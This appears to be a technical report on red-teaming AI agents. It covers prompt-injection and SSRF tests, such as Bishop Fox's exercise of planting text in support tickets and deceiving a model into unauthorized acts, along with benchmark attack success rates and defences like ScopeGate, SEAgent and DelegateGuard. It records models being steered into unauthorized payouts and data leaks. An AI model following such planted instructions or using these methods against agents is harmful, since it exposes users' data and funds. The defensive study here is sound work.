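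### Escape's test of LiteLLM

Testers can also use a listener to disprove an apparent finding. Escape, which sells automated security testing, tested for SSRF in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many model providers. Escape installed its own copy of LiteLLM, created an ordinary user account and looked for features that accept a web address.

Escape first tried to make the document-ingestion feature open the address of the cloud metadata service. LiteLLM rejected the request as badly formed before reaching the code that fetches documents. The request's five-second delay therefore didn't come from the server trying to connect to an unresponsive address, although that could cause a similar delay.

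Escape then sent a valid request containing its listener's address, and the listener recorded a visit. The feature had the flaw, but the delay had not been evidence of it. A developer could reasonably have dismissed the original report after trying to reproduce it.

| Feature | Who could use it | Result | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document ingestion | Any user with a key | Request sent | Any check on the address |
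| Search connection test | Administrators | Request sent | A check on addresses in nested fields |
| Model connection test | Administrators | Request sent and response returned | The same |
| MCP connection test | Not stated | Nothing reached the listener | No finding |

LiteLLM's developers had added a check for forbidden addresses after an earlier report about the search connection test. The check covered only the top-level fields of a request, but the test reads the address from a nested field. The MCP connection test returned connection errors that could have been mistaken for a finding, but Escape dropped it because no request reached the listener.

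Escape's conclusions about document ingestion go further than its evidence. It writes that an attacker could use the feature to steal credentials on any large cloud provider, but its test machine was not on AWS, and the request to the metadata service timed out. Escape also classes this flaw as blind, and a plain request isn't enough for Microsoft's metadata service or Amazon's newer one. Testing LiteLLM on a cloud machine with a dummy role would have settled the question.

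### Bishop Fox's Otto Support exercise

In Otto Support, a tester has to combine several small findings. The system is an MCP server with 19 tools at four privilege levels, and Bishop Fox recommends running it in a container, with Claude Code as the agent. It also encourages players to read the source code, because some solutions may require it. One solution, which Bishop Fox demonstrates in its article on confused deputies, goes as follows:

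1. The tester creates an account and finds four internal services and the range of ticket numbers.
2. The account should be able to change only its own tickets, but it can also write to other customers' tickets.
3. The tester adds text to those tickets, where an agent may later read it.
4. An internal metadata service for the component that signs access tokens turns out to expose its keys.
5. With those keys, the tester gains the role of a support agent and compromises other customers' accounts.

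The model recognised some actions as malicious or unauthorized, and Bishop Fox had to deceive it into performing them. In a second article, Bishop Fox combines SSRF with a different weakness, in which a service checks that a token is valid but not that it was issued for that service, and so returns data the user has no right to see. A tester who finds such a service should list the token in the inventory under every service that accepts it.

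In the final article, Bishop Fox tests the tools without using a model. The testers scan a network, find a modified version of the server and call its tools directly with a program called MCP Inspector. The server blocks an ordinary user from reading or editing somebody else's ticket, but it lets the same user delete one, because it has no check of its own for deletions and there is no model to refuse the request.

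A tester should try important tools both directly and through the agent. A direct call shows what the server permits, while a call through the agent shows whether planted text can lead the model to make that call. If a check on the server blocks the direct call, it will also block the model from making the same call with the same identity.

Bishop Fox put the flaws in Otto Support deliberately, so the exercise gives no idea how common they are in real systems.

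### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and automated scanners

After working through the inventory, a tester can use public lists of attacks to look for gaps. OWASP, a community organisation that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the categories, which include:

- goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do;
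- tool misuse, in which the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully;
- identity and privilege abuse, in which the agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials or access;
- supply-chain vulnerabilities, which include compromised tools and prompts.

OWASP (2025) links the categories to real incidents, classing the planted instructions in Amazon Q, for example, as tool misuse. The categories give testers and managers shared names for the problems, but they overlap. If a support ticket leads the research assistant to email customer records to an outsider, the attack involves goal hijack, tool misuse and arguably privilege abuse. A team could mark all three as tested after that one attack without ever examining `fetch_url`.

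MITRE ATLAS is more detailed and breaks attacks into techniques, such as discovering an agent's tools and invoking them. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* notes that an agent may have tools its users can't access directly, so testers have good reason to compare each user's rights with the agent's. But the same technique covers both reading a calendar and making a payment, so testers still need the inventory to judge how serious a call would be.

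Both lists change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS now has monthly releases. OWASP (2026) has also released a new edition of its separate list for LLM applications, with more links to ATLAS and to its own list for agents. A year-old test plan may therefore omit techniques that both organisations now describe.

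Automated scanners can run far more trials than a person. The scanner in Promptfoo's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Plugin* writes plausible requests for an assistant to open internal addresses, then grades the response. Grading can catch an answer that contains a password or the contents of an internal page. However, it can miss a blind request, which may leave no trace in the answer, and it can mistake a false claim of opening a page for a real request. A listener would catch both errors by recording the requests that actually arrive.

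By default, the plugin fails any assistant that shows even a basic ability to fetch an address, which a citation fetcher is supposed to have. Raising the threshold to "high" avoids this, but the assistant then passes even when it reveals internal host names. The plugin also uses a generic public address unless the operator supplies internal ones, so somebody has to know which internal addresses matter.

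*CART* (2026) automates more of the attacker's work. It gives a language model the names of the agent's tools and has it design a harmless-looking task with planted instructions, a poisoned tool description or an instruction meant to take effect in a later round. It can then adapt its next attempt. But if the list of tools omits a link preview, the attacking model doesn't receive that information, so even an adaptive scanner depends on how complete the list is.

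### What a clean result shows

Suppose the tester plants instructions in a ticket, runs the assistant 50 times, and it never attempts to send the customer list. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058.

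The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. At a true rate of 2%, a tester would still see 50 clean runs more than a third of the time. It would take 299 clean runs to bring the bound below 1%.

A success rate below 1% may not be low enough. An outsider who can file 100 tickets, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

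The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Fifty runs with the same ticket measure only that ticket's success rate with that model and configuration. If the tester draws 50 different tickets at random from a larger collection, the bound applies to the collection's average success rate.

The 6% bound applies to tickets chosen at random, so it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who chooses them deliberately. Suppose 999 of 1,000 tickets never work and one always does. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a random sample of 50 will miss the working ticket 95% of the time. But an attacker who keeps revising a ticket may find the one that works, and can then use it every time.

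## Can the model be relied on to refuse injected instructions?

An attacker can keep revising a support ticket until it works, but developers also keep training their models to ignore instructions planted in tool output. Many add filters, which are separate models that look for planted instructions in the text an agent reads.

There are good reasons to rely on these measures. A company gets much of the benefit by switching to a newer model, without changing its tools. Training also helps where restricting permissions can't, for example when a task needs both `query_db` and `send_email`, or when planted text only makes the agent give a false answer, as in Pedro and colleagues' job-posting attack.

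Models have also become much better at resisting injected instructions. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company now trains its models against. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, reports that this attacker's indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against the newer GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to the kind of attack the model was trained on.

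### The current benchmarks

Researchers used to compare models on two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Both give an agent simulated tools and plant instructions in the text the tools return. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

AgentDojo is still in use, but developers have moved to harder tests as their models learned to resist the older attacks. OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for this reason. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark after Claude models had almost stopped failing it.

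Both companies now report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. The competition also tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. The competition's paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

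An attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeds when planted text redirects the agent toward a harmful action, such as data theft or an unauthorized payment, in a test environment. The figures for Claude Opus 5 below are from its system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan also publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models released up to November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's injection figures.

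| Model | Who reported the result | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 15 | 94.3% |

The companies' figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies tested, failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, which may explain the difference. Opus 5's failure rate is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, and Astra's is just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, so Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra.

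These discrepancies are all far smaller than the gap between these models and Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia that anyone can download and run. A company that replaced Argon with Nemotron to save money or keep its data in-house would lose most of the protection that training provides.

### From one attempt to many

Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate against an attacker who combined several known techniques and adapted them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk. A short calculation shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

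1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, the 63% given earlier for 100 tickets.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that earlier model, which can be compared with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate:

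| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because the measured rate averages scenarios, some much harder to attack than others. Suppose half the scenarios are immune and the attacker has a 9.4% chance per attempt in each of the others. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but after 100 attempts it is only about 50%, because the attacker has succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the immune ones.

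A company whose agent resembles a vulnerable scenario can't rely on that average. It needs to know how its own agent performs with the tools and kinds of incoming text that agent handles.

A limit of 15 attempts may also understate the risk, because an outsider can file more than 15 tickets, although someone may notice. They can also buy access to the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise on it in private. The company would then see only the ticket that worked on the copy. The copy will differ from the real assistant in its system prompt and tools, so the ticket may still fail.

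### Where the planted text arrives

The success rate of injection attempts against a single model varies with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts rose to 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

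Against its successor, Opus 4.8, an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. VentureBeat puts the rate for the browser agent much higher, at 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is a remarkable improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

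*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) traced planted text through 950 runs of agents built on five models. The text contained a unique marker that showed whether an agent had read it, stored it, passed it on or acted on it. Every model read the planted text. When summarising material for later use, Claude dropped it in all 164 runs, while GPT-4o-mini passed it on in 53%. DeepSeek's model always followed planted text that arrived through tool output but never followed text that arrived through its memory.

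A model's failure rate also depends on the purpose of the test and the attacks the tester chooses. OpenAI built one test around a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access, and repeatedly revised it to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's average failure rate in the GPT-Red test was under 4%, so neither figure is its failure rate against attacks in general.

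### Cheaper models

The companies that publish system cards test their best models, but a business that processes thousands of support tickets a day may prefer a cheaper model. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but concedes that using such a model won't always be cost-effective.

Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit of agent frameworks found no default check on argument values, also reports tests of 27 models. The tests used planted text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The average attack success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, which he considers suited to high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagships.

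These rates measure attempted unauthorized actions in a sandbox, not breaches. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model issued a forbidden call or revealed a planted marker. The test software blocked any real effect. In a real deployment, a check on the call's arguments or a limit on the account's permissions might have stopped the call.

The two averages have no confidence intervals, and there were exceptions in both groups, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. Model age may also explain part of the difference, because the cheaper group includes GPT-4o-mini, which was released in 2024 and attempted the forbidden action every time. But price seems to matter even within a single generation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the action in 98% of trials, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

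TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results, indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often on average against two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol (3.77%). In Anthropic's tests on Gray Swan's attacks, however, the other GPT-5.6 versions did worse than Sol. So a buyer should not assume that a cheaper model is as resistant as a larger one from the same family, or that it is less resistant.

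In separate tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared this framing with a crude one that simply asked for the same action:

| Model | Crude request | Presented as part of the task | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |

A company that tested Gemma only with the crude request would have found no problem. But with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, presenting the action as part of the task lowered the attack's success rate in Spanish from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic warns that the drop may reflect the model's difficulty with the test's tool format. He based these comparisons only on his own collection of attacks, each with a single exchange.

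### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences. Some newer training methods therefore train the model against an attacker that keeps changing.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it more resistant, however. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect successful injections against a small model, then trained a copy of the model on each collection. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. But when the researchers tried three unfamiliar attacks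 on 40 difficult tasks, the most effective one hijacked the PISmith-trained model on 19 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained model on 11.

Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly repeated what the model had already learned. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it.

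Existing attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks worked on them against the unprotected model, so adaptation accounts for only part of the difference. The training did not make the agent less useful. One hardened model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training.

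Filters can interfere more with the user's work. In the same study, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent behind it finished only 16% of the users' tasks. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the information the user needed. Filters also miss attacks that read like ordinary business correspondence. OpenAI describes one such attack, an email about a company restructuring, that worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

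An attack may contain no suspicious instruction. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces user approval of each action with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials, using an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios. His attack did not tell the model to do anything harmful, so training the model to refuse harmful instructions did not protect against it.

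PromptArmor claims to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its newer benchmark built around long office tasks. It also claims that this is the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor sells security services, but its broader claim fits the other evidence. Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted it may never be fully solved.

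A resistant model is worth paying for in the research assistant because it will ignore most planted text. But the company should not give the assistant unchecked access to customer records and email on the strength of a 2% rate. A single successful injection could expose every customer's records, and controls outside the model still work when the model fails.

### Planted text on the open web

All of these rates apply only to attacks that have reached the agent. One way to study how often attacks reach agents is to search the web for planted instructions, as Google did in 2026 using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

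A search like this counts planted text but doesn't measure the harm it causes. A planted page does damage only if an agent opens it, the model follows the instructions, the agent has a tool with enough authority, and the resulting call passes whatever checks exist. One instruction that works on a page employees visit every day is more dangerous than ten thousand copies of an instruction that every current model ignores. Some of the text may also be a joke or a researcher's test.

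An archive also misses some of the most likely attacks. It does not contain private emails, support tickets or uploaded files, and it can miss pages that show planted text only to an AI company's fetcher, as Ayush Paul's site did with Claude.

Harm is harder to count. Most of the data thefts through planted text described so far were demonstrations by researchers. Criminals would not publish their results, and victims may never find out about a theft because the assistant's answer can look normal, as it usually did in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

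## Which controls limit what a steered agent can do?

When a model follows planted text, the harm depends on what the agent's tool calls can do. An operator can limit this by restricting the credential each call carries, checking the call's arguments, setting rules on where data may go, giving sub-agents narrower permissions, or requiring a person's approval. Some controls, such as a read-only database role, a fetcher's address check or a rule on which URLs an agent may open, protect only one kind of tool. The controls below can cover most or all of an agent's tools.

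### Tokens limited by user, task and time

Suppose the research assistant gets a new access token for each task. The token identifies the employee, lists what the assistant may do (its *scopes*), and expires after a few minutes. When the assistant summarizes a competitor's product page, its token has no scope for the customer database, so the database refuses any query that text planted in the page leads the model to write. To answer a question about recent complaints, the assistant needs a scope for reading tickets, but not for reading customers' contact details.

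The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, separates requirements (MUST) from recommendations (SHOULD) for such tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to specify which server it wants a token for, and a server to reject any token meant for a different one. It only recommends short token lifetimes.

A server also must not pass its client's token to another service. For example, an MCP server that calls a calendar service must use a separate token from the calendar's own authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the calendar service might otherwise rely on the MCP server to have checked the token, its logs could show the wrong source for the request, and a thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a relay to take data.

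An MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, broke this rule by sending its clients' tokens straight to Nextcloud, according to Glama's *ADR-005*, a copy of the project's design document. The developers planned to accept only tokens that name both the server and Nextcloud, or to exchange each token for a separate Nextcloud one. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written two months before the current version of MCP, points out that MCP forbids passing tokens through but leaves developers to work out how a server should act for the user on other systems.

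MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" for an attack on proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to one outside service. The attack doesn't involve a language model:

1. An employee connects to a calendar service through the proxy and approves access on the service's consent screen. The service stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers their own client with the proxy, giving an address they control as the place to send the result. They then send the employee a link that starts a new connection.
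3. The employee clicks the link. The calendar service knows the proxy by a single ID, whichever client is behind it, so it recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the calendar as the employee.

The employee approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. MCP therefore requires the proxy to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and to ask the user before it contacts the calendar service. The consent page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the tokens. The July version deprecates the kind of automatic registration that the attacker uses in step 2, but some servers still support it.

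These rules do little against a planted support ticket, because the assistant is a legitimate client presenting a valid token to the right server. Narrow scopes would help more, but MCP's advice only partly supports them. It recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when an operation needs them. If a ticket led the assistant to look up contact details, the employee might see a request for more access. But clients should also keep their existing scopes when they ask for new ones, and if a server's first request for authorization doesn't specify any scopes, the client may ask for all of them. Over a long session, a token can come to cover much more than the current task. To prevent this, the runtime would have to start each task with a fresh token.

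MCP also makes authorization optional. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), reports that many implementations have no authentication. Those that have it often don't distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete.

The July version came out after that guidance. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says it turns the lessons of confused-deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements". But WorkOS (2026) notes that one central requirement, naming the intended server in token requests, has been mandatory since June 2025 and is still often missing, so stricter wording in the July version may not improve compliance.

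### Checking each call with ScopeGate

Even a narrow token permits many different calls. A scope for changing a merchant's payout account lets the agent set it to any account, including an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate therefore checks the argument values after the model writes a call and before the tool runs.

Suppose an email tells a merchant's assistant that the payout account has changed, and the model calls `update_payout_account` with the attacker's account number. ScopeGate applies these checks in order:

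1. The tool must be in the operator's policy. This one is, so ScopeGate continues.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value on the operator's list. The list for this tool contains only the merchant's own account, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
3. If a call moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's ceiling.
4. If the tool needs protection against repeats, the call must come with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a request it has already handled. Trusted software supplies the key, not the model.
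5. ScopeGate allows a call that passes all of these checks. If anything goes wrong during a check, it denies the call.

A carelessly written policy can still leave gaps. ScopeGate checks only the arguments that the operator has restricted, so an argument the operator forgot will pass, much as the proxy setting did in Strands Agents. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so an attacker could issue many refunds just below it. Step 4 confirms only that a key is present, so the payment service has to check whether the key has been used before.

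Step 2 protects the merchant only because the email can't change the list of accounts. If the model could add to that list, or write a new policy for each task, the planted text that produced the malicious call could also produce a policy allowing it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out model output in the policy at every stage, including when the operator first writes it, when a conversation starts and when software later updates it.

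This rule is easy to break indirectly. A company might fill the list of approved recipients for `send_email` from its customer database. If the assistant can edit customer records, a planted instruction could add the attacker's address to the list, and a later one could have the assistant send email to it. If filing a ticket creates a customer record, an outsider might be able to add an address without the assistant.

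Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks, including account names with invisible characters or look-alike letters, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. The tests did reveal that an earlier version accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for undefined results. That version rejected any amount greater than the ceiling, but NaN is never greater than anything. The current version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

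In a second test, an attacking model received the reason for each denial and could revise its next attempt. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

These zeros are less surprising than they look, because no wording can make an attacker's account equal to the one on the list. The tests mainly check for programming errors in that comparison. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten calls are too few to show whether a policy suits a real business. The payments were simulated, and the same person wrote the tool and the tests. He did not test DNS rebinding, timing attacks or longer campaigns.

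When an emailed request looked like a routine finance update, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. ScopeGate's check blocked every attempt without having to detect that the email was an attack.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have invented this kind of control, and names MiniScope, an earlier framework for restricting agents to the permissions they need, as closely related work. Some commercial products also enforce rules outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, which IntuitionLabs quotes, permission rules are enforced by Claude Code rather than by the model.

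A list of allowed values works well for payout accounts, which rarely change. It works less well for `send_email`, because employees often write to new people, and hardly at all for `run_code`, whose main argument is a program.

### Following the data with SEAgent

ScopeGate examines one call at a time. It will allow any email to a supplier whose address is on the approved list, even if the email contains the customer list. To prevent that, the runtime has to track what the agent has read.

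Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs. One records who delegated authority to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can go. A tool call should be acceptable under both. SEAgent, a system by Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, uses the second kind of graph. It gives each tool five labels:

- whether the tool acts on local data, outside services or physical devices;
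- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- whether its effects have low, moderate or high sensitivity;
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered;
- whether its output is general or personal.

As the agent works, SEAgent adds an arrow to the graph for every transfer of information. If the research assistant opens a web page and then tries to send an email, the graph contains a path from `fetch_url` through the agent to `send_email`. That path is enough to trigger a rule, and SEAgent doesn't try to determine whether the page influenced the email.

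Two of the rules in Ji and colleagues' tests target indirect prompt injection. One denies any write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. The other denies `send_email` after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Similar rules cover untrusted document databases and untrusted agents. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas ScopeGate denies calls to any tool the operator hasn't listed.

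With suitable labels, the second rule stops the assistant from following instructions in a planted ticket to email customer records to an outsider. It also stops a sales manager from having the assistant email the same records to a colleague. The published rules would miss another leak, in which the assistant puts a customer's name in a URL and opens it. An operator would naturally label `fetch_url` as a read tool, but the first rule covers only writing and executing, and the second only email. The operator would have to add a rule for fetches.

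A single label for the whole tool doesn't fit `query_db`, which returns both outsiders' tickets and the company's own records. If the operator labels its output as unfiltered outside content, the assistant can't make a sensitive change after any query, even one that returned only company data. If the operator labels it as trusted, a planted ticket gets the same trust as an invoice. Splitting the tool in two, one for tickets and one for customer records, would let the operator label each correctly.

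### What SEAgent costs in usefulness

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in a separate compartment with its own model. They measured security on AgentDojo and usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank:

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
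| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks, two tools | Not applicable | 18.3% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks, three or more | Not applicable | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent is clearly easier to work with than IsolateGPT. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, but its low false alarm rate was measured on a different set of tasks, so these results don't show how often it raises false alarms on AgentDojo.

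The usefulness figures in the table also leave out SEAgent's memory component. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each request, because otherwise one visit to a web page would restrict every later call. A separate model selects which earlier results to bring back for the next request, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph. With this component on, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

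Ji and colleagues also report that SEAgent improved results when several agents worked together. They turned off the labels and rules for that test, so it measures the memory component and the overhead but not how much legitimate work the rules would block.

Only two legitimate tasks set off a false alarm. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms but seems unwise, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

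Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. Mellafe Zuvic's rule would sensibly forbid this, because a poisoned tool description could cause the labelling model to mark a dangerous tool as harmless, and a person checking hundreds of labels might miss the error. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all tools come from a trusted source, which isn't true of many MCP servers.

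### CaMeL and the hijacked argument

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. As Ji and colleagues describe it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and plans the sequence of tool calls. A quarantined model processes text such as emails and web pages but cannot choose which tools run. If an employee asks for a summary of a competitor's page, the plan has no step for sending email, and text on the page cannot add one.

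Planted text may still affect a call's arguments. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access.

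This is a single demonstration by researchers proposing a rival system, and they report no success rate. They don't say whether any rule limited which IDs the door tool would accept, and they left CaMeL out of their benchmark comparison. The example shows that a fixed plan isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show how secure or useful CaMeL is overall.

SEAgent would probably refuse the owner's request. If the operator labels the messages as unfiltered content from outside, the first rule denies sensitive actions such as opening a door, even if nobody has tampered with the message. This would keep out the attacker that CaMeL let in by doing what the owner asked, but it would also keep out the daughter. The owner wants the agent to accept the ID only if the daughter sent the message, which requires a reliable label on that message, not just on the tool that reads messages.

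### Narrowing authority with DelegateGuard

Each handover to a sub-agent is another chance to limit authority. In the invoice example, a finance agent made a payment because the main agent hadn't told it that the task was read-only. *DelegateGuard* puts such limits in a *grant*, a record that the runtime keeps where no model can alter it. A grant specifies:

- the agent that may use it;
- the purpose of the task;
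- the types of data the agent may move;
- the operations it may perform;
- the destinations it may send data to;
- how many further handovers it may make.

When an agent delegates work, the new grant can narrow the delegating agent's permissions but can't widen them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent has a sub-agent format the text. The sub-agent's grant lets it transform the text and send it only to the user. If the contract contains planted instructions to send its clauses to an outside address, any attempt to follow them fails because the grant doesn't include that address.

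Before each action, the monitor also confirms that every grant in the chain is still active. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the main agent's grant and all those derived from it. A sub-agent waiting in a queue then can't act when its turn comes.

The researchers ran scripted agents through five workflows, with and without attacks, and compared several defences:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
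|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which types of data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Block on outgoing text that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On these figures, DelegateGuard does no better than a list of approved destinations. In a separate test of ten attacks, DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all. In each attack, a sub-agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong type of data to an approved destination.

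The researchers also had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, play the agents over several turns. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in nine (20%) with DelegateGuard, and the agents completed every legitimate task. All nine leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can see. One workflow in five had a public destination, so the 20% leak rate would differ for a company with a larger or smaller share of such workflows.

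### Proposition 1

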